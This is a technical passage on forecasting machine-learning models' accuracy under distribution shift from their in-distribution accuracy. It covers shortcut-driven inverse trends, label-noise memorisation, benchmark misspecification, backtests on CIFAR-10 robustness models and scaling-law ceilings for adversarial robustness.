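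Teney and colleagues also prove that a shortcut can produce a trade-off even if its relationship to the target doesn't reverse under shift. Their proof concerns linear regression, where the shortcut is the target value plus some noise, and the shift changes the amount of noise. Suppose the target has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the shortcut's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in-distribution and 2 under shift. Always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of 1 in both settings. The best in-distribution prediction, 0.8 times the shortcut, lowers the error to 0.2 in-distribution but raises it to 2.6 under shift. The shortcut still tends to increase with the target under shift, but a weight of 0.8 is too large for the added noise.

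Methods that use additional knowledge about the task can avoid this trade-off. They have exceeded both the highest in-distribution accuracy and the highest accuracy under shift in the Camelyon17 experiments.

### How selecting models hides the trend

Researchers usually keep the version of a model with the highest in-distribution accuracy and discard the others. On Camelyon17, this can remove the differences that would reveal an inverse trend. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes through the training data, with all ten networks on one plot, they got a nearly vertical band that hid the falling trends within the networks.

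A standard formula for restricted ranges shows how strong this effect can be. Let r be the correlation across all models, and u the standard deviation of in-distribution accuracy after selection divided by its value before. If the relation is linear with constant scatter, and selection depends only on in-distribution accuracy, the correlation among the remaining models is

r′ = u · r / √(1 − r² + u² · r²).

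With r = −0.8 and u = 0.1, this gives r′ = −0.13. For 50 models, the 95% interval for r′ runs from about −0.40 to 0.15, so the analyst would probably report no trend.

Teney and colleagues give an example from a benchmark called Spawrious. Its creators tuned all models for in-distribution accuracy and found no correlation between that accuracy and accuracy under shift. But the models all scored 98 to 99% in distribution, a range too narrow for the experiment to have had much chance of finding one.

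Testing many architectures may not solve the problem, because different architectures can learn the same shortcuts. Including different seeds and training lengths helps. Each network's checkpoints then need a separate trend, for the same reason that model families do.

### Label noise and nuisance features

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong training labels can also turn a rising trend into a falling one. The paper attributes this to *nuisance features*, which are irrelevant to the task. A model that has to fit every training example cannot predict the wrong labels from the relevant features, so it uses nuisance features to memorise them. This may do little harm on familiar data, but a shift in the nuisance features can change many of the model's answers.

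Their theorem covers linear classifiers, which predict from the sign of a weighted total. The shift leaves the relevant features alone. The theorem has three conditions, here for inputs with a positive total:

- Every nuisance feature that the classifier uses has a weight of at least τ and at most M, ignoring signs.
- On average, the shift moves these features against their weights by at least γ, with larger weights counting more.
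- No total exceeds τ · γ · k, where k is the number of nuisance features in use.

Under these conditions, the shift reverses the classifier's answer for such an input with a probability of at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k · (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

C is the highest total and σ measures how much the shift varies from input to input. When τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the risk grows quickly with the number of nuisance features in use. The probability is guaranteed to be at least 22% with 50 features and at least 99% with 100. If the shift follows a normal distribution, the actual probabilities for an input with the highest total are 76% and 99.9%.

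More training data can raise in-distribution accuracy while lowering accuracy under shift. This happened in a simulation with one relevant feature, 299 nuisance features and noisy labels. With clean labels, both accuracies rose. The trend between the two accuracies also depended on the direction of the shift. It was negative when the shift pointed strongly against the classifier's weights and turned positive as the shift became perpendicular to them.

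Sanyal and colleagues then tested the idea on satellite images. They built a training set in which the region of the world went with the label and, in one version, gave each label a 50% chance of being corrupted. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks in different configurations. The results were:

| Training labels | Fit to the training set | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
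| Noisy | Imperfect, for example because training stopped early | Positive but weaker |

A regional shortcut without label noise was not enough to reverse the trend, and neither was noise that the model did not fully memorise. On Colored MNIST, the trend was similarly positive at low noise levels and negative at high levels.

A 50% noise rate is probably far higher than in most carefully labelled test data, and the researchers deliberately created the link between region and label. The experiments therefore show that this combination can reverse a trend, but not how often it does. A reversal is probably more likely for a classifier trained for many passes over a noisy dataset than for a model that is trained on each example once or twice and never fits all the wrong labels.

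### Test sets that leave the shortcut intact

A rising line could mean that models have not learned harmful shortcuts, or that shortcuts don't hurt accuracy on the shifted test set. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the second explanation applies to many popular benchmarks. They call a benchmark *misspecified* if it is meant to test resistance to shortcuts but its shift does not make the shortcuts harmful.

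They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition in words. The shortcut's link to the label must either reverse under the shift or become weak enough compared with the noise.

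In the example with cows and camels, "sufficiently weak" means that the background is less reliable than the shape, so q must be below 80%. The slope is −3 when the background is right half of the time, and so carries no information, and −0.5 when it is right 75% of the time. But at q = 85%, the model that always follows the background has the highest accuracy on both test sets, so the benchmark rewards the model that relies most on the shortcut.

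Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used benchmark collections, and found accuracy on the line in most of them. For better tests, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change which features correlate with the label. They also recommend prioritizing benchmarks without accuracy on the line.

A missing line can have other causes, such as noise from the small number of slides in Camelyon17's shifted set. An analyst should rule out such noise before concluding that a benchmark is well specified.

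Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on its purpose. If a farm in the area where the training photographs were taken wants to count its cows, the background will remain useful, and a test set that preserves it is appropriate. The resulting forecast is unreliable for places where relying on the background fails. The shifted sets that give the tightest lines, and thus the most precise-looking forecasts, may be the least informative about those places.

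### Finding subsets that reverse a trend

Even a shifted set with a clear rising trend can contain many examples on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such examples with a method called *OODSelect*:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data.
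2. Record which shifted examples each model gets right.
3. Choose how many examples the subset should contain.
4. Search for the subset of that size on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy, using probit-transformed accuracies.

Trying every subset is impossible, so the search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually. A penalty keeps their sum close to the chosen subset size.

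The researchers counted a trend as inverse if the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The table shows the largest such subsets they found:

| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| VLCS, another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita, new camera-trap location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
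| Camelyon17, one new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camelyon17, another new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| CivilComments, demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full shifted set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. For the camera-trap photographs, it was 0.89 on the full set and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The excluded photographs tended to resemble the training data, for example by showing a bobcat in the centre of the picture in daylight. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures.

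Correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how much they change, so a share of 77% doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of the X-rays. Suppose a stronger model scores 20 points lower than a weaker one on a fifth of this subset and the same on the rest. Its accuracy on the whole subset is only 4 points lower, but across many such models the correlation could be close to −1. If the stronger model also gains 30 points on the remaining 23% of the X-rays, its overall accuracy rises by almost 4 points. Judging the effect therefore requires both the subset's size and the slope.

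### Could the search create the effect?

A search through thousands of examples will find some inverse relations by chance. Suppose we had ten models and 6,000 images, and success on an image had nothing to do with in-distribution accuracy. About 7% of the images, or roughly 400, would still have a correlation below −0.5. A test set made of these images would show a strong inverse trend for those ten models, but the trend would disappear on ten new models.

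Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the models into three groups: one to choose the examples, one to tune the method, and one to measure the correlation. The inverse trends held in the last group, so chance differences between models do not explain them. In a stricter test, they did not split any architecture family, such as ResNets, across groups. This weakened the inverse correlation but did not change the conclusion.

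Two comparisons address other explanations. Random subsets kept the strong positive trend of the full set. On the examples that models misclassified most often, the correlation was near zero, which suggests that the method does more than collect difficult images.

Wrong labels in the shifted set could still explain part of the inverse trend. In a two-class task, if every label in a group of images is wrong, a model that classifies 90% of the images correctly will match only 10% of the labels, while a model that classifies 70% correctly will match 30%. The better model then scores lower even if neither model uses a shortcut. The near-zero correlation on the most misclassified examples is some evidence against this explanation, but genuinely hard images in the same group could mask the effect of wrong labels. Checking the labels of a random sample from each selected subset would be more convincing.

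The check held out models, not examples, so it doesn't show that one could recognise the same kind of example in newly collected data. There is some evidence that this is possible for the X-rays, where one group of pleural findings appeared in 68% of the selected images, compared with 61% of the full set. AI models asked to describe how the selected photographs differed from the others did not give consistent results.

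The inverse trend may also disappear when the type of model changes. For vision-language models not specifically trained on these datasets, correlations on the selected examples were positive, from 0.62 for VLCS to 1.00 for Camelyon17. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, since the models' web training data may have included the datasets, or both test sets may differ equally from that data. An inverse trend, like a rising one, may therefore not carry over to models trained on other data.

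### Collapsed models can create a line

Besides hiding an inverse trend, a plot can show a misleading rising line if it includes *collapsed* models, which give the same answer to every input. On a balanced two-class test, a collapsed model scores 50% both in-distribution and under shift, so its point lies on the diagonal for reasons unrelated to robustness.

Suppose ten working models average 86% accuracy in-distribution and 70% under shift, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 3.5 points, and the two accuracies are unrelated. If we add five collapsed models, a line fitted to all 15 on logit axes has an r² of about 0.88 and predicts 80% accuracy under shift for a model with 95% in-distribution accuracy. Based on the working models alone, there is no reason to expect more than 70%.

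The line joins two clusters, models that learned the task and models that didn't. Weak models help estimate a slope only if they have learned something, so an analyst should check their predictions before including them. The analyst should leave out any model that almost always predicts the same class and repeat the fit.

### Predicting from other shifted sets

In-distribution accuracy is still a generally useful guide to accuracy under shift, despite the inverse trends. The broadest evidence for this comes from Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on many datasets and compared several measures as predictors of accuracy under shift. In-distribution error was the best general predictor apart from results on other shifted sets, which were better still.

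According to Teney and colleagues, that study also found that the relation depended on the dataset. Some plots showed a rising line, while others showed a vertical band, a horizontal band with poor accuracy under shift for every model, or no clear pattern. None showed a falling line, which Teney and colleagues think could be due to the selection of models. Their own results prove that inverse trends exist, but they say it is hard to estimate how common these are. In-distribution accuracy therefore remains a sensible starting point for an unfamiliar shift, provided that someone checks it against data from that shift.

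The cow and camel example shows why a second shifted set can help. Suppose the background is right for 40% of the images in this second set, compared with 30% in the set we want to predict. Write z for a model's accuracy on the second set. The model loses x − z = 0.5 · s on the second set and x − y = 0.6 · s on the target, so

y = x − 1.2 · (x − z) = 1.2 · z − 0.2 · x.

This holds however good the model is at recognising shapes and however often it follows the background. A model with 85% accuracy in-distribution and 60% on the second set will score 55% on the target. In-distribution accuracy has a negative weight because, among models with the same accuracy on the second set, those with higher in-distribution accuracy rely more on the background.

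The calculation works because the same shortcut is less reliable in both sets. Blurred photographs with the usual backgrounds would not show how much a model depends on grass. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a collection of 1,444 trained models for testing such predictions, notes that earlier work on performance prediction rarely used the datasets common in research on domain generalisation and subpopulation shift.

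A second shifted set is also less useful for distant forecasts. It can help predict how an existing model will do on data that are expensive to collect or label, but for a model that nobody has trained yet, z is unknown too, and the forecaster needs another trend to predict it.

### What to inspect before extending a line

If the points on the scatter plot form two clusters or a narrow vertical band, r² and the slope mean little. An analyst can add models with different seeds and training lengths, plot each network's checkpoints in a separate colour, and check whether accuracy under shift has started to fall among the most accurate ones.

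The next step is to split the shifted set into groups known in advance, such as hospitals, camera locations or day and night, and fit a trend to each. On linear axes, the overall slope is the average of the group slopes, weighted by each group's share of the images. Suppose each one-point gain in in-distribution accuracy comes with a 1.5-point gain on daytime photographs and a 1-point loss on night photographs. With 30% night photographs, the overall slope is 0.7 · 1.5 − 0.3 · 1 = 0.75. If more than 60% of the photographs in deployment are taken at night, the overall slope becomes negative. The combined forecast would then be unusable, but the separate forecasts for day and night would still hold.

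An analyst who suspects a particular shortcut can measure its reliability directly. For animal photographs, the analyst can remove the animals, train a small classifier on the backgrounds alone, and test it on both sets. Its accuracies on the two sets estimate p and q. Testing models on animals against a plain background gives a rough value for a. If q is well below a, then a new model that gains accuracy by relying more on backgrounds will do worse on the shifted set, even if all the earlier models lie on a rising line.

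To check whether a model has memorised label noise, researchers can relabel a random sample of training examples, find the ones whose original labels were wrong, and measure how often the model reproduces those wrong labels. If it reproduces nearly all of them, it has memorised the noise, and researchers should measure its accuracy under shift before assuming that it follows a line fitted to models that have not memorised noise.

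## Testing forecasts on later models

In a backtest, an analyst fits a baseline curve to models released up to some date and checks its predictions against later models. The 2020 ImageNet curve would have failed this test on CLIP. A backtest is the most direct evidence about a forecast, but it only covers accuracies that later models have reached, and most published forecasts go well beyond those.

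### How to run a backtest

1. Choose a cut-off date and fit the curve to models released by then. Settle the axes, the matching of classes and the list of excluded models at this point too.
2. Compute a prediction interval that allows for the scatter of individual models as well as the uncertainty of the line.
3. Measure later models on the same two test sets with the same code.
4. Put each later model's in-distribution accuracy into the curve and compare the result with its accuracy under shift.
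5. Do the same for simple rivals, such as a straight line on raw axes and the rule that the gap between the two accuracies stays at its earlier average.
6. Report the average error and the share of models inside the interval, grouped by how far they are above the fitted range.

Because step 4 uses measured accuracies, the backtest checks only the relation between the two accuracies. A forecast of when models will reach the crossing point needs a separate test.

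An analyst who has already seen the later models may choose the axes or the baseline to suit the results. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) labels its probit fit as post-hoc and separate from the pre-registered analyses. In that fit, later checkpoints of distilled models gained accuracy under shift more slowly than the trend predicted. The direction was the same in every usable fit, but the baseline had only 24 models between 82.5% and 89.3% in-distribution accuracy, a range the paper considers too narrow to determine the line properly.

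*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) is a useful precedent for the third step. For models missing from the testbed of Taori and colleagues, it ran the original benchmark code where possible and otherwise used the same set of labels. But it measured robustness as the ratio of the two accuracies, which does not test the fitted curve.

The analyst should also decide beforehand what counts as a miss. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) requires a robustness method to lift a model at least one standard deviation above the curve on the logit scale and to improve its accuracy under shift. If the scatter around the curve is normally distributed, about one ordinary model in six will be that far above it by chance, so a backtest on 12 later models should produce about two false alarms on average.

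### A split at the end of 2020

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assessed 706 models designed to withstand adversarial attacks. It lists results for 20 CIFAR-10 models from papers dated 2019 to 2023, enough for a small backtest. Its figure for accuracy under shift gives equal weight to natural shifts and to corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. The first comparison uses accuracy without any attack.

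The eight models from 2019 and 2020 had in-distribution accuracies between 83.3% and 89.6%. A least-squares fit to them gives

accuracy under shift = 1.098 × in-distribution accuracy − 26.75

on raw axes, and w = 0.583 and b = −0.323 on logit axes. The average gap was 18.3 points. The table shows the mean absolute errors of the three rules, in percentage points, for the 12 models from 2021 to 2023:

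| In-distribution accuracy of later models | Models | Same gap | Raw line | Logit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 4 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 to 2.8 points above it | 5 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 3.6 to 5.6 points above it | 3 | 1.69 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| All | 12 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Both lines clearly beat the assumption of an unchanged gap, mostly because of the models outside the fitted range. All 12 models fell inside the 95% prediction intervals of both lines, while two fell outside the interval for the unchanged gap. The raw line's intervals extended 1.2 to 2.1 points in each direction.

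The raw line predicted too low a score for nine of the 12 models, and the logit line predicted too high a score for ten. The most accurate model, at 95.2%, scored 79.0% under shift, compared with predictions of 77.8% from the raw line and 80.5% from the logit line. The true relation probably bends upward a little, but less than the logit line does. The fit to the older models could hardly have shown this, because r² was 0.97 on both raw and logit axes.

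This was a fairly easy test. The models all belong to one broad family, and none is more than six points above the fitted range. Several of the later ones were trained on millions of images that generative models made to imitate CIFAR-10, but this was a much smaller change in training data than with CLIP. The list also over-represents the leading models, so a more thorough backtest would use the full leaderboard.

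### Why randomly held-out models are too easy

Researchers often test a fit by setting aside a random share of the models and predicting them from the rest. This usually overstates how well the curve would predict the next generation, because the remaining models include close relatives of those set aside. A held-out model from 2023 will typically fall between other 2023 models used in the fit, some of which may share its training method, so predicting it is interpolation.

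We can see the difference in the same 20 models by looking at *adversarial accuracy*, the share of images a model still classifies correctly after an attack. Here the familiar score is adversarial accuracy on the standard images, and the shifted score is adversarial accuracy on the changed ones. The table gives the mean absolute error for the 12 later models when each is predicted from the other 19 models, and when all 12 are predicted from the eight older ones.

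| Rule | Predicted from the other 19 | Predicted from the eight older models |
|---|---|---|
| Same gap | 1.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Raw line | 1.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Logit line | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |

The raw and logit lines do about equally well in the first test, but the logit line predicts later models considerably less accurately in the second. Assuming an unchanged gap does even worse, because the average gap grew from 21.1 points among the older models to 24.5 among the later ones. Forecasts in the first test already reflected that growth because they used data from the other later models.

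In this split, 11 of the 12 later models fell inside the raw line's 95% interval. Even a short extrapolation can fail, though, if a new method has an unusual weakness. The one model outside the interval was trained with a method called HAT and was only 0.8 points above the fitted range. The line predicted 38.1% for it, but it scored 35.1%. Li and colleagues found that its adversarial accuracy falls by 46 points on images with Gaussian noise, while the average fall is 9 points.

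Testing on only one kind of shift can also be misleading. *ODP-Bench* compared ten methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. Earlier papers had mostly tested such methods on synthetic corruptions. Most of the ten worked well on those corruptions, but they generally failed on natural shifts.

### A ceiling for adversarially trained models

Li and colleagues also made a long-range forecast of their own. They fitted straight lines to raw adversarial accuracies and extended them to a hypothetical model that withstands every familiar attack on the standard images. The predicted ceiling is

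slope × 100 + intercept.

They did this for two kinds of shift. The first changes the images and keeps the type of attack, and the second keeps the images and uses attacks that the model did not meet in training. The results, in per cent, were:

| Models | Changed images | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small change to every pixel | 66 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10, limited total change | 71 | 35 |
| ImageNet, small change to every pixel | 43 | 52 |

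Individual shifts differed widely from these averages, with predicted ceilings ranging from almost 0 to 100%. For fog on ImageNet, the slope was about 0.1, so ten more points of adversarial accuracy on the standard images would add only about one point on the foggy images.

The researchers say they verified the forecast, but they did so by looking for techniques that lift models above the line, not by backtesting. The techniques included extra data, augmentation, larger models and special training methods, and most had little or no benefit. Under new attacks, however, three training methods beat the line by 9.4, 10.7 and 16.2 points. The model trained with the last of these, which dates from 2020, had an adversarial accuracy of 53.8% against familiar attacks and 46.2% against new ones. The second figure is already close to the 52% that the line allows for a perfect model. That ceiling is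 best read as a limit on methods that stay near the line.

The split at the end of 2020 provides some support for the ceiling on changed images. A raw line through the eight older CIFAR-10 models gives a ceiling of 67%, and a line through all 20 gives 66%, so the forecast would have been almost the same three years earlier. Li and colleagues also obtained 66% from a much larger collection.

The most robust model in the list reached only 70.7% on the standard images, so the last 29 points of the line are untested. The ceiling also depends on using raw axes, since a logit line always ends at 100%. At 85% on the standard images, the raw line through the eight older models predicts 56% under shift and the logit line predicts 65%. The raw line has been more accurate so far. If anything, its predictions are slightly too high, since the four most robust models all scored 0.5 to 1.2 points below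 it.

Li and colleagues say that the accuracy of the forecast depends on the R² of the fit. On shifts with a weak trend, such as noise and fog, the correlation weakened further when they removed the worst models, and they conclude that mostly strong models depart from the trend. Some weakening is expected whenever the range of accuracies shrinks, but the finding is still a warning, because strong models matter most for a forecast of the ceiling.

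### A ceiling from scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, forecast adversarial accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 images from the resources used in training. Their forecast involves no shifted images, but it raises the same questions about extending a curve. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted the loss with

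L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, so E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones. When loss is converted into accuracy, the formula predicts that adversarial accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect artificial images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips current at the time.

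The formula worked well for short extrapolations. It predicted the loss on two artificial datasets that the researchers had left out of the fit. They also used their scaling laws to choose a network size for the computing budget of an earlier leading model. This network had less than a third of the earlier model's parameters but scored 71.59% against a standard set of attacks, while the earlier model scored 70.69%. With a larger budget, the researchers reached 73.71%, a new record.

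None of these results tests the ceiling, because Bartoldson and colleagues' best model used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations, many orders of magnitude fewer than in the forecast. At that distance, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of formula. The researchers tried three approaches, two of which include a minimum loss above zero. For one artificial dataset, those two put the minimum at 0.56 and 0.55. The third, a power law without a minimum, predicts a loss of 0.50 for the same dataset at 10²⁵ operations, which is below both minimums. The researchers regard the three results as similar, which is fair for choosing the size of the next model but not for establishing a ceiling.

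They also compared the ceiling with human performance. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the best model got wrong. They assumed that people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, which put average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because the object had become unrecognisable or looked like something from another class. Without these images, the model's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

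The invalid images are a good reason to expect a ceiling below 100%, but the close match between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The human estimate comes from three people on the research team, and the assumption about the other images meant it could not be lower than 73.71%. The attacks also targeted one network, and attacking a different one would have produced different images and possibly a different human score.

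Progress since then has been slow. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, which was published in July 2026 but lists only models from 2024 or earlier, has an adversarial accuracy of 75.28%. That is 1.6 points above the record of Bartoldson and colleagues and about 15 points below their ceiling. The slow pace fits their forecast, but it would also fit a ceiling of 85% or 95%. The same model could provide a new test of the other forecast, because the raw line through the 20 models of Li and colleagues predicts a score of about 48% for it on changed images.

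### Consistency on saturated tasks

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make a more optimistic forecast for language models. They argue that a model becomes robust on a task as it approaches a perfect score, so robustness will improve on its own as tasks saturate. They tested nine openly available models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked each question in 24 configurations, which combined two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions (one without noise) and two settings for output randomness.

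Robustness here is the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer in all 24 configurations. Across the 54 model-dataset pairs, a straight line relating this share to accuracy had a slope of 1.05 and explained 92.4% of the variance.

Consistency is different from accuracy under shift. A model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent, and a model can answer every version of a familiar question the same way but still fail on new questions from another source. High accuracy does guarantee some consistency. If a model averages 97% accuracy across the 24 configurations, its errors can affect at most 24 × 3% = 72% of the questions, so it is consistent on at least 28%. At 99% accuracy, the minimum is 76%.

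Ashury-Tahan and colleagues address this with a random baseline, in which a model with accuracy p has a chance p of being right in each configuration, independently of the others. The chance of being right in all 24 configurations is p²⁴, which is 48% for p = 97% and less than 1% for p = 80%. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, the baseline was between 33% and 54%, while the models' consistency was between 81% and 94%, so accuracy alone does not explain the high consistency.

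This baseline is easy to beat, though, because it treats all questions as equally difficult. Suppose a model always gets 90% of the questions right and has a 70% chance of being right on each version of the rest. Its accuracy is 97% and its consistency is 90%, far above the baseline of 48%, yet its answer to every difficult question still depends on the wording. Beating the baseline shows that errors concentrate on certain questions, but it is weaker evidence of robustness than the comparison suggests.

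The line also mixes easy and hard tasks. Average accuracy was 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so much of the trend comes from differences between datasets. Within one dataset, models with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in consistency. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, two models from the same series were one point apart in accuracy, but one was consistent on 78% of the questions and the other on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that efforts to measure robustness separately may deserve less emphasis. The BoolQ result suggests otherwise, because someone choosing between those two models would learn little about their consistency from their accuracy. The study made no predictions for later models.

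In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues found more mixed results. They fine-tuned 19 language models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and tested them on data from other sources (shifted data). On 14 pairs of training and test sets, at least one model scored above 90% on the standard test and lost no more than 3 points on the shifted data, which supports the idea that some gaps close as accuracy rises. The gap remained on many other pairs, and no reading-comprehension model scored both above 90% on the standard test and similarly high on the shifted data.

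Larger models also continued to fail on *contrast sets*, groups of slightly different examples with different correct answers. A model passes only if it gets every example in the group right. Flan-T5-11B did much better on the original examples alone than on whole groups, and asking it to reason step by step hardly helped. Part of that gap comes from the scoring rule, since a model that is right 90% of the time would pass only 73% of groups of three if its errors were independent. Scoring examples one at a time avoids this problem. The best score on the changed BoolQ examples, counted this way, was 79.3%, 9.9 points below the same model's score on the standard test.

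Simple tests of basic skills gave similar results. Every model trained to recognise duplicate questions scored above 89% on the standard test, but each scored above 95% on fewer than half of the 53 skill tests. On seven of those tests, no model scored above 60%. Bigger models generally did better, though the gains levelled off and accuracy on some tests fell by 10 points from one size to the next.

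The two studies agree about film reviews, where Gupta and colleagues' best score on contrast examples was 95.7%, almost the same as on the standard test. They disagree about BoolQ, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues count as saturated. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested newer models, which might do better on the changed questions, but rephrasing a question tests a different ability from changing its correct answer. Small average losses at high accuracy seem common in recent models, including the multimodal models Saxena and colleagues tested, but there is little evidence that every kind of gap closes.

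### Forecasts of a crossing point

There seems to be no published forecast of the accuracy at which ordinary models will reach ideal robustness, so such forecasts have no track record. The closest equivalents are the ceilings of Li and colleagues and of Bartoldson and colleagues, who both predict that a gap will remain.

One older fit does imply a turning point that later models have passed. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that more accurate ones were easier to fool. For one type of attack, the average size of the change needed to mislead a model followed

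size = [2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻².

The predicted size of the change an attacker must make to an image falls to zero at an accuracy of 88.2% and becomes negative above that, which is impossible. The best ImageNet model of 2022 had an accuracy of 91.0%, so the formula cannot hold for that model, regardless of how an attack on it would turn out. The paper used the fit only to compare existing models and made no forecast at 88.2%. A quick check for impossible values near the top of the accuracy scale can reveal this problem without testing later models.
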